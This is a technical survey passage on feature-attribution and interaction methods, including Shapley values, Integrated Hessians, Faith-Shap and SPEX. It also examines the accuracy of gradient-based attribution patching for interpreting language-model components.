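The best-known theoretical result against complete scores is the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024). It shows that, in a precise sense, users of such scores may do no better than random guessing about the model's behaviour near the input.

A user sees the scores and picks between two hypotheses about what the output does as one feature moves within an interval around its actual value. The hypotheses might be, for example, that the output rises or that it falls. Let p be the user's worst-case chance of being right when the output rises, and q the worst-case chance when it falls. The theorem is that p + q can't exceed 1, a total the user could reach by tossing a coin.

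The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear, with "linear" in the limited sense given earlier, which concerns only models without joint effects.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the interval, as a black pixel does when the actual pixel is light grey.
- The possible models include those that follow either hypothesis inside the interval and are straight lines on both sides of it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

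The proof is short when the baseline is a constant. Suppose the model g depends only on the feature in question. Completeness and linearity then fix the feature's score at g(x_i) − g(b_i). Changing the slope of the straight line outside the interval can give g(b_i) any value without changing the model's behaviour inside. So a model that rises inside the interval and one that falls there can give the feature the same score, and that score can be any number.

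Removal has the same limit, as the earlier pair u and 3u − 2u² showed. The theorem is therefore a reason not to use any score measured from a distant baseline as a guide to small changes, but it is no reason to prefer removal scores to shares. The raw gradient uses no baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

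The theorem rules out two common inferences: that increasing a feature with a positive score will raise the output, and that a feature with a score of zero makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second inference in a 2021 study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu, Shemra Rizzo and colleagues, who concluded from Shapley values close to zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' overall results for survival.

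A defender of complete scores can reply that a share of 4.5 describes the whole step from the baseline to the input, and that the scores were never meant to answer this question. The theorem does not change what the share describes. This is a good defence of the scores, but it does not justify using them to advise a loan applicant on which figure to change.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer evidence against another possible reply, that the theorem concerns the worst case and training may produce better-behaved models. They proved that, for certain baselines, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the very simple models a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution.

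The other evidence comes from their tests on eight datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, to check whether the scores predicted which way the output moved and how sensitive it was. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to chance. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets, so the image results don't show that completeness in particular is the cause.

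The theorem is about what users can infer from the scores of methods that are both complete and linear, such as the Shapley value and integrated gradients. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* instead takes it to mean that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once, so that choosing a method means choosing which properties to keep.

### Simple models as the way out

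*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative result to more methods and shows when it stops applying. It compares the models that fit the prediction a user has seen with the models that fit both the prediction and the explanation. An explanation is "informative" if it narrows down the predictions that the model could make on a random set of other inputs.

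By this standard, Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can match all of these outputs and still predict anything on a finite set of other points. If the user knows the tree has limited depth, the same scores become informative.

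The result also holds for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. These models have no joint effects to divide, and the Shapley value is exactly each feature's own contribution minus the average of that contribution. The scores are still uninformative because the model can vary so freely, and a better rule for dividing joint effects would not solve this.

Gradients are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because the slope can change between the input and any other data point. Seeing explanations for any finite number of inputs does not help. Gradients become informative when the user knows limits on both the slope and how fast it changes.

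A user who knows the prediction and a removal score can work out the output at one other input, the one with the feature removed. By Günther and colleagues' reasoning, the user can infer nothing from this about the surrounding inputs without knowing a limit on how quickly the output can change.

Their standard is strict because an explanation must rule something out with certainty. They leave probabilistic arguments to future work. They cover only tabular data and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging. For high-stakes uses, they recommend publishing information about the model's complexity alongside the scores.

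*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem. When features u and v are strongly correlated, training can produce equally accurate models, some relying more on u and others more on v. A ranking that is the same for all of these models must be wrong for some of them, unless it leaves u and v unranked. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair of features) in this situation. This affects removal as much as the methods that divide joint effects. A removal score can be exactly right for one model and wrong for another trained on the same data.

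## The case for reporting joint effects separately

A single score per feature can't show how much of the score comes from the feature alone and how much comes from its joint effects with other features, whether the method counts joint effects in full or divides them. Each feature has a Shapley value of ½ in uv, which needs both features, in u + v − uv, which needs only one, and in ½u + ½v, where the features add up. Telling these three models apart requires reporting joint effects separately.

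Joint effects are common in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which makes it look as if the model treats "fails" as praise. A separate positive score for the pair "never fails" describes the double negative correctly.

Joint effects can also help explain why one model does better than another. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment classifiers. A pre-trained transformer classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and a smaller convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In the transformer, "not" and "bad" had a positive joint effect. Most joint effects in the convolutional network were negative, such as the one between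 "movie" and "not".

### The difference between two removals

The simplest measure of a joint effect needs nothing beyond removal. In the running example, removing u lowers the output by 6 if v is present, but only by 3 if v is already gone. So 3 units of u's removal score depend on v. For any two features i and j, this pairwise difference is

[f(x) − f(x without i)] − [f(x without j) − f(x without both)]

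= f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both).

The joint effect of u and v is 7 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 3. Swapping the two features gives the same number, so v's removal score depends on u exactly as much as u's depends on v.

The pairwise difference distinguishes the three models that the Shapley value could not. It is 1 for uv, −1 for u + v − uv and 0 for ½u + ½v. When features raise the output, a positive difference means they reinforce each other and a negative one means they overlap.

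The signs reverse for features that lower the output. Janizek and colleagues found positive joint effects among the adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", because each extra adjective lowers the sentiment score by less than it would alone.

Measuring the joint effect of one pair of features takes four runs of the model. Measuring it for every pair among n features takes 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 runs, or about half a million for 1,000 features.

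### Which joint effects the difference includes

With only two features, the pairwise difference equals the joint effect H({u,v}). With more features, it also depends on which others are present.

At the full input, i's removal score is the sum of H(S) over all sets that contain i. If j is already gone, only the sets that contain i but not j are left in that sum. Subtracting the two sums gives

pairwise difference at the full input = Σ H(S), over every set S that contains both i and j.

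At the baseline, where all other features are absent, the pairwise difference is the formula for H({i,j}) itself.

In the study-room model, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the difference for desk and lamp depends on whether the book is present. It is 5 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 2 when the book is present and 0 when it is absent, because the desk and the lamp have no effect without the book.

The joint effect of all three objects is the difference between the two contexts, 2 − 0 = 2. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proves the general version of this step, which recovers any H(S) from differences in smaller contexts.

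The full-input difference stays close to the input the user asked about, but it counts joint effects of three or more features more than once. In the study room, the only joint effect is worth 2, but all three pairs get 2, for a total of 6. Effects can also cancel. If two features have a joint effect of 1, and the same two features and a third have a joint effect of −1, the pair's difference is 0. The baseline version isolates H({i,j}), but it does so by testing the model on inputs such as a film review with only two words left.

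### The link to second derivatives

We can lower u and v by an amount h each instead of removing them completely. The pairwise difference is then 6h² − 3h³. Dividing by h² gives 6 − 3h, which is 3 for full removal (h = 1) and 5.7 for h = 0.1, and approaches 6 as h approaches zero. This limit is the mixed second derivative f_uv = 6u at the input, where u = 1.

The pairwise difference relates to the mixed derivative as a removal score relates to the gradient. It equals the product of the two features' distances from the baseline and the average mixed derivative over the rectangle whose corners are the four inputs. In the example, the mixed derivative is 6u, which averages 3 over this rectangle and equals 6 at the input.

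In flat regions, the mixed derivative at the input can be zero even when two features have a joint effect, just as the gradient can be zero there when a single feature has an effect. In ReLU networks, the mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists, because these networks are piecewise linear. For max(0, u + v − 1.5), a zero mixed derivative would indicate no interaction, but the pairwise difference is 0.5.

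### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues address the problem of flat regions by averaging second derivatives between the baseline and the input. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice. In the running example it works as follows:

1. Compute the integrated gradients score of u as a formula that holds for any input. With a zero baseline, it is φ_u = 2u + u² + 2u²v, which equals 5 at (1,1).
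2. Treat φ_u as if it were the model and apply integrated gradients to it. The term 2u²v has order three and v appears in it once, so v gets a third of its value, or 2/3. The remaining 13/3 goes to u.
3. Do the same for v, whose score is φ_v = v + u²v. Here u gets 2/3 and v gets 4/3.

| | Share for u | Share for v | Integrated gradients score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of u | 13/3 | 2/3 | 5 |
| Score of v | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |

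The four shares add up to the output of 7. The share of i's score that goes to another feature j has the formula

Γ_{i,j} = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ·∂_i∂_j f(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ,

where ∂_i∂_j f is the mixed derivative. The share that i keeps has a similar formula with an extra term for the first derivative.

These shares do not completely separate joint effects from solo effects. The term 3u²v is worth 3, but its two off-diagonal shares add up to only 4/3, and the other 5/3 goes into the diagonal shares of u and v. Even for uv, where neither feature has an effect alone, all four shares are ¼. Janizek and colleagues interpret a feature's diagonal share as its main effect after subtracting its interactions, but that is not the same as its solo effect H({i}).

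Integrated Hessians can still reveal interactions that single-feature scores miss. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the exclusive-or function, which works like the earlier example u + v − 2uv. When both features were on, integrated gradients again gave each a score of zero, but Integrated Hessians gave each feature 5.48 for itself and −5.48 for its interaction with the other.

In practice, a program replaces the double integral with a sum. In the paper's tests, fewer than 300 sample points were enough, and about 50 were often enough. For ReLU networks, the method replaces every ReLU with softplus, without retraining. A smoother softplus needs fewer points but makes the network differ more from the one the user wants to explain.

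On simulated data with known pairwise interactions, the method found the strongest ones about as well as sampled Shapley-based methods and better than several faster methods. It was also much faster than the Shapley-based methods, one of which would have needed an estimated 1,000 hours to score all pairs of 500 features on 1,000 inputs.

### Larger groups of features

Joint effects can involve more than two features, and a complete report would list H(S) for every set. To shorten the list, people choose a maximum set size, called the order. They then have to decide what to do with the joint effects of larger sets.

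Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley-Taylor index keeps H(S) for every set below the chosen order, k. For a pair at order two, it adds the features in a random sequence and computes the pairwise difference with only those features present that came before both members of the pair. It then averages this over all sequences. Sets at higher orders work in the same way, and the result for a set S of size k is

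Σ H(T) / C(|T|, k), over every set T that contains S,

where C(|T|, k) is the number of subsets of size k in T. So each larger joint effect is divided equally among its subsets of size k. The scores sum to f(x) − f(b), and at order one they are the Shapley values.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes Integrated Hessians as a continuous analogue of the Shapley-Taylor index, but the two methods can give quite different values. For the function uv, the Shapley-Taylor index of order two assigns the full value of 1 to the pair and zero to each single feature.

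Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a different goal. They want scores that predict the model's output on any masked input when someone adds up the scores of all the sets still present. Faith-Shap finds the scores with the smallest weighted squared error over all masked inputs, while requiring the predictions to be exact for the full input and the baseline. The weight of a masked input with s of the n features present is proportional to

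(n − 1) / [C(n, s)·s·(n − s)].

At order one this also gives the Shapley values. At higher orders, effects above the limit can change the scores of smaller sets as well as those of the largest sets reported. The study-room model has one joint effect of three objects, so at order two the indices have to put it somewhere else:

| Set | Joint or solo effect H(S) | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
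| Book | 3 | 3 | 2⅔ |
| Desk | 0 | 0 | −⅓ |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | −⅓ |
| Each of the three pairs | 0 | ⅔ | 1 |
| All three | 2 | – | – |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The model outputs 0 for a scene with only a desk and a lamp, but the Shapley-Taylor scores predict ⅔ and the Faith-Shap scores predict ⅓. Over the six scenes with one or two objects, Faith-Shap has half the total squared error of Shapley-Taylor. But it gives the desk a score of −⅓, even though adding a desk never lowers this model's output.

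Tsai and colleagues criticise the Shapley-Taylor index for scoring sets smaller than its order only at the baseline. In their example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the result, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because its members may not cooperate. The Shapley-Taylor index of order two gives 0 to every person and +0.1 to every pair, which suggests that pairs help. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. If each pair subtracts 0.2 instead, all the Shapley-Taylor scores are zero, even though groups of two to ten people produce a positive result.

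This is a good argument for Faith-Shap as a summary of how the model behaves across many masked inputs. The Shapley-Taylor scores below the top order are better for someone who wants to check an individual score by running the model, because each measures a specific set of removals.

Faith-Shap also took fewer model runs to estimate than Shapley-Taylor in Tsai and colleagues' tests. On 15-word film reviews, it needed 887 runs to estimate the interactions between pairs of words to a set accuracy, while Shapley-Taylor needed 2,781. Calculating either one exactly takes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 runs, one for each way of masking the words.

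### Searching for the few large effects

Limiting the order of interactions still leaves too many to check when the input is long. A 1,000-word text has about 8.25 trillion sets of five words, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of any size. Kang and colleagues' SPEX assumes that most interactions are close to zero, a property called sparsity, so it can search for the large ones without checking every set.

SPEX searches for Fourier coefficients instead of H(S). The coefficient F(S) compares the average output over masked inputs with an even number of S's features present to the average with an odd number present, and takes half the difference. For u and v, the even cases output 7 and 0 and the odd cases output 3 and 1, so F({u,v}) is ½·(3.5 − 2) = 0.75. A simple formula converts the coefficients back to joint effects:

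H(S) = (−2)^{|S|} × Σ F(T), over every set T that contains S.

Here that gives 4 × 0.75 = 3. In the Fourier form, small errors in the outputs stay small because each coefficient averages over all masked inputs. H(S) instead adds and subtracts up to 2^{|S|} outputs, so their errors can accumulate.

The search has four steps:

1. Run the model on a batch of 256 masked inputs. The pattern of masks makes it possible to turn the outputs into 256 sums, each of which adds up the coefficients of a different collection of sets. Because few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
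2. Repeat the batch with certain features switched from present to absent or the other way round. F(S) changes sign if S contains an odd number of the switched features, so the pattern of sign changes over many batches identifies S. An error-correcting code, of a type developed for digital communication, determines which features to switch. This lets the program identify S even if noise gives some wrong signs.
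3. Group the coefficients in two other ways and run the same kind of batches for them.
4. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so the program searches again until it finds no more.

For 1,000 features, the published formula gives roughly 38,000 runs. That is a tiny fraction of the possible sets, but about 38 times as many runs as removing each feature once would take.

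Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, HotpotQA and DROP, a set of questions that require operations such as counting or sorting facts in a passage. Inputs had from about eight to about 1,000 features, which were words or sentences. They measured how well each method's scores reconstructed the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per input. For large inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score single features, such as SHAP. On inputs short enough to run methods that list every interaction, SPEX matched their accuracy.

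In HotpotQA, people marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's ten strongest interactions overlapped more with these sentences than did the interactions from Faith-Shap or a related index, and SPEX needed fewer runs. In one 128-sentence example, its strongest three-sentence interaction was among exactly the three sentences people had marked.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They gave the model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction between "pulling", "lever" and those two occurrences, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that the model may have overfitted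 to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the wording.

### Fewer runs with boosted trees

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for most large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by using a pattern in SPEX's results. When a set of features had a large coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually did too. They tested this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks by taking the sets with the largest coefficients and checking the smaller sets formed by leaving out one feature. On average, more than 80% of these smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

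Some of this pattern comes from the Fourier form. The model uv has no solo effects, but its coefficients for {u}, {v} and {u,v} all have size ¼. An interaction that needs five features has one non-zero H(S) but 32 equally large Fourier coefficients, one for each subset. The finding therefore doesn't show that words with a strong joint effect also have strong effects alone.

ProxySPEX uses the pattern in three steps:

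1. Run the model on random masks, which keep about half the features on average.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the outputs. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, which takes no further runs of the original model, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy of the trees on the two tasks they examined.

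Trees suit this pattern because they split the data on one feature at a time. If u affects the average output, a tree can split on u first and then split on v where u is present and v matters more. The exclusive-or function gives a tree no useful first split, because adding either feature leaves the average output unchanged. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do badly when sets of features have large coefficients but their subsets do not.

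They tested the method on four datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Features per input | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | 256–512 | 20 |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 64–128 | 50 |
| DROP | words | 256–512 | 50 |
| MS-COCO (captioned images) | image patches and words | 60–85 | 50 |

ProxySPEX reconstructed outputs about 20% better than the best single-feature method (roughly 15–25%, depending on the number of runs). It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for film reviews and fivefold for captioned images, partly because fitting the trees also takes time.

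The baseline in these comparisons was LASSO, which fits one weight per feature to the same masked runs and pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The 20% advantage is therefore over a linear summary of random masks, not over single-feature removal scores. The test masks also removed about half of each input, so the result provides little evidence about how well the scores describe small changes to the full text.

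Butler and colleagues got more direct evidence that interactions are useful by pruning attention heads. They took groups of three layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 heads per layer, and measured the model's accuracy on history questions with 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads. They then used either ProxySPEX or LASSO to choose which heads to keep. On new questions, the networks pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate for all three groups of layers and every number of heads they tried. Interactions within a layer also made up a larger part of the result in the deeper layers.

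### Objections to separate scores

Kang et al. and Butler et al. both acknowledge that a list of 200 interactions is much harder to read than a ranking of words. The Fourier coefficients are particularly hard to interpret because they depend on whether a number of features is even or odd. Converting them to H(S) makes them easier to understand, as in "these words have an effect only together", but the list can still be long. Users who already suspect a particular pair, such as "never" and "fails", can avoid the list by computing the pairwise difference in four runs.

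Joint effects also depend more on the baseline than removal scores do. In the running example, the baseline value of v affects the joint effect of u and v but not u's removal score. So a reported interaction between u and v partly reflects the value chosen to represent "absent". For data with no natural baseline, Janizek and colleagues propose Expected Hessians, which averages the results over many baselines from the training data. This makes the result less dependent on any one baseline value but makes it depend on the choice of data.

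The most recent criticism is about whether the interactions correspond to anything people recognise. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, rate interpretation methods on five levels of evidence, from basic accuracy to new experiments that confirm a method's findings. They find that SPEX partly meets three levels and rate it "unaddressed" on the other two, which are a shared understanding of the results among the people who use them and confirmation by new experiments.

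Sanchez and Yu argue that complex interactions between words or phrases are hard for researchers to interpret and don't directly match existing knowledge. They also question the HotpotQA comparison, because people had marked only which text was relevant, not how the pieces worked together. An interaction can therefore overlap perfectly with the marked sentences without showing that the model combined them as a person would.

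Yu also co-authored SPEX and ProxySPEX, so this is not criticism from a rival group. But the assessment is short and relies on published results. Sanchez and Yu did not test whether people misunderstand SPEX's output, so their rating reflects only a lack of evidence that people understand it.

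## How far does the gradient miss the true effect?

Anyone who can run the model can measure how far the gradient's estimate is from the true effect of removing a feature. This measurement can settle one disagreement between defenders of removal and defenders of the gradient. The size of the error matters to people who study the inside of language models, whose projects may each score thousands of components on hundreds of prompts.

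### Patching one component

Activation patching starts with two matched prompts. One might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The other swaps a name so that the answer changes. To test an attention head, one of the units that carry information between tokens, a researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces that head's output with its output on the second, and the later layers compute from the altered value. The head's effect is the resulting change in the log-probability of "Mary".

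This is single-feature removal. The feature is the head's output, and the baseline is the value from the second prompt. Let a be the head's output on the first prompt, a + δ its output on the second, and M the final score as a function of that output. The effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a),

which is the removal score with its sign reversed. Attribution patching estimates it by ∇M·δ, the slope times the change. That is gradient × input with a non-zero baseline, again with the sign reversed. For Llama-3.1-8B, one backward pass replaces 1,024 runs per prompt, one for each head.

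### Adding the second-order term

The estimate misses the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and a remainder of higher-order terms. Zhang and Wang add the second-order term back. For u in the running example, it is ½·8·(−1)² = 4, which corrects the predicted change from −10 to −6. A program can compute this term without building all of H. It takes the dot product of the gradient and δ, then runs a second backward pass on the result to get Hδ.

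Dividing the size of this correction by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |½δᵀHδ| / |∇M·δ|.

The score is 0.4 for u and 0 for v, whose estimate is exact. Zhang and Wang tested a threshold of 0.3 on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a small language model. The threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

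They also report that correcting only the flagged components of GPT-2, at a threshold of 0.1, achieves 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. That figure seems to leave out the compute needed to calculate R. The numerator of R is the correction, so anyone who has calculated R can correct the estimate with almost no extra compute. R is more useful for choosing which components to actually patch.

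A single second-order correction can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the output is u⁵ and we remove u at u = 1, so the true change is −1. The slope is 5 and the second derivative is 20, so the gradient alone gives −5 and the corrected estimate is −5 + 10 = +5, which is further from the true change. The multi-step version of the correction splits the patch into K equal steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each one.

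| Estimate for u⁵ | Predicted change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −5 | 4 |
| One correction | +5 | 6 |
| Two steps | +0.16 | 1.16 |
| Five steps | −0.85 | 0.15 |

Zhang and Wang prove that the largest possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², as long as the second derivatives don't change too abruptly along the way.

### Errors on the heads that matter most

They tested the corrections on three kinds of task. The first is the name task with Mary and John. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence about a war that began in a given year and should choose a later year for its end. In the factual task, it completes a statement of fact. In the last two, the second prompt is the original with one token replaced by a random one.

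The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.41 | 0.62 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
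| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |

The uncorrected estimates are poor on most of these tasks. The correction helps a lot on the name task, except on Pythia-410M, where one correction more than doubled the error, as it would for a function like u⁵. Five steps brought the error slightly below its original value.

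The best result, a drop from 7.41% to 0.62%, is also the most doubtful. Greater-Than requires a two-digit number to be a single token. Zhang and Wang attribute the missing entries in that row to Gemma's tokenizer, which splits such numbers in two, but this should have ruled out the other two entries as well.

They also say that one correction reduces this top-five error by 72–90% for attention heads, but their figures don't support this. The reductions range from 4% to 62% in twelve of the fourteen tests, the exceptions being Gemma on Greater-Than and Pythia-410M on names. The 72–90% matches a different measure, the median relative error over all heads, which fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. That median describes a typical head, while people usually run these methods to find the few heads with large effects.

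On the factual tasks, errors of 32–64% remain even after five steps, and curvature may not be the reason. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients on one head at a time, with everything else fixed. This averages the slope along the exact path that the patch takes, so with enough points it must equal the patching effect. With ten points, its errors on the factual tasks were within half a percentage point of the five-step method's. On Pythia-410M's name task, its error rose from 17.26% with 10 points to 18.47% with 35, although it should have approached zero.

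Perhaps the output changes so sharply somewhere along the path that 35 points miss the change. It seems more likely that the estimates and the measured effects differ for another reason, such as a mismatch in how the program set up the two calculations. If so, the table understates the gradient's accuracy on factual tasks.

### Which part of the network bends the output

Zhang and Wang's main conclusion is that the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component itself. They compared the curvature of the final output with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the fixed nonlinear function it applies to its summed input. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A correction based on the neuron's own curvature gave errors of more than 750%, far worse than no correction.

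Their other measurements point the opposite way for neurons. A researcher can patch a neuron just before its activation function or just after it, and the only thing between the two places is that function. These are the median errors:

| Component patched | Model | Attribution patching | One correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, before its activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
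| Neuron, before its activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |

More than four fifths of the error disappears when we patch after the activation function, so the later layers don't cause most of it.

The chain rule suggests why the local correction failed anyway. If z is the neuron's summed input and h(z) its output, then

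d²M/dz² = (dM/dh)·h″(z) + (d²M/dh²)·h′(z)².

The first part is the neuron's own curvature times the slope of the later network, and the second comes from the later network's curvature. Zhang and Wang describe the local correction as ½h″(z)δ², which leaves out the slope dM/dh. The correction therefore isn't in units of the output, and its failure is only weak evidence about where the error comes from.

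Their conclusion holds for attention heads, though almost by definition. They patch a head's output after the attention step, and the next operation is linear, so any curvature has to come from later in the network.

### Attention weights and relevance scores

Attention can cause a particularly large error when the feature is a token. A head uses the softmax function to divide its attention into shares that add up to 1. Suppose one token gets a share p, and we gradually mask it, with w going from 0 (present) to 1 (removed). Its share is then

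p(1 − w) / (1 − pw).

The slope at w = 0 is −p(1 − p), but removing the token changes the share by −p. The gradient predicts a change of −0.09 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, while the true changes are −0.1 and −0.9. The more a head relies on one token, the more the gradient understates the effect of removing that token. This is another case of saturation, which is common in the attention heads of language models.

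AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) is a version of attribution patching that adjusts the gradient at the softmax and blocks some of its other paths. In Zhang and Wang's reimplementation, it lowered the median error for Pythia-410M's heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, compared with 1.0% for the second-order correction. Another variant, RelP, replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

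*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP as approximations to removal, using film reviews and BERT, an older language model. An attention head multiplies its attention weights by "values", which hold the content of each token. One version, AttnLRP, sends half of the score back through the weights, and therefore through the softmax, and half through the values. The other, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends the whole score through the values.

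| Correlation with removal scores | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On short reviews, ignoring the softmax, as CP-LRP does, worked much better than following its slope. You and colleagues switched between the two rules layer by layer and found that ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. CP-LRP can't account for attention shifting to other tokens when one is removed, but this apparently did less harm than a misleading slope.

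They also prove that AttnLRP lacks implementation invariance. For example, when the score for the product 2·3·4 = 24 is split in half at each multiplication, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2·3)·4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2·(3·4). Removing any one input lowers the output by 24 in both cases.

The correlations may be somewhat too low because You and colleagues scaled the scores for each review to sum to one, which reverses every sign when the total is negative. The low correlations for integrated gradients are also weak evidence about the ordinary gradient, which they did not test, because integrated gradients moves all tokens together and does not estimate the effect of removing one. Still, the best correlation in the table is only 0.52, so none of these methods can replace removal on this model.

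### When the correction costs more than the measurement

Correcting an estimate is worthwhile only if it takes less computation than measuring the effect. Zhang and Wang give two inconsistent accounts of how much computation the correction takes. They count two backward passes per head, but they also say that a single product covers all the heads in two passes, and that each head's correction can be read from its own part of the result.

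The single product does not give the same correction. In the running example, the second derivatives at the input are 8 for u, 0 for v and 6 for the pair. If both features change by −1 in the same product, u's part is 8 + 6 = 14 instead of 8. The corrected estimate is then −10 + 14/2 = −3, but the true effect is −6. The extra 6 in u's part comes from the interaction between u and v, which has no effect when only u changes.

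This can outweigh the correction in a large model. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measured these second derivatives for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on the name task. For the median head, the second derivatives shared with other heads had a combined size 77 times that of the head's own.

Avoiding the problem requires computing a separate product for each component, and the same study measured how long this takes. The table shows results on the name task for one 14,336-neuron layer of Gemma-2-9B. The reported error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

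| Method | Neurons corrected or measured | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | none | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| One correction | 256 | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Five-step correction | 256 | 1.31% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP, described below | 256 | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Activation patching | all 14,336 | 0 | 125.24 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. In a test on attention heads, one second-order product took as long as about 15 exact measurements. Part of the gap comes from the implementation, which ran the exact measurements 16 at a time and the products one at a time. But a multi-step correction needs several passes to approximate what one forward run gives exactly, so it is hard to see a use for it on one component at a time.

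### Errors that components share

Zhang and colleagues use exact measurements in a way that takes less compute. Each measurement shows a component's true effect and the error of its gradient estimate. If other components have similar errors, a few measurements can improve many estimates.

For a single prompt, their method, Guided-AP, works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
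2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and measure eight neurons from each, 64 in all.
3. Take the median of the 64 errors and add it to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron.
4. Measure the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates and use their exact values.

Compared with using the same computing time to measure only the largest estimates, Guided-AP lowered the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% on the name task, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. It did better on at least 96 of the 100 prompts in each task. On Qwen3-32B, the improvement was 14–18%.

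The shift helps because many errors in a layer have the same sign. On Gemma, however, at least three quarters of a layer's errors shared a sign in only about half of the cases. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings. The estimates were already good on average before any correction, with total errors of 1.4–1.8%.

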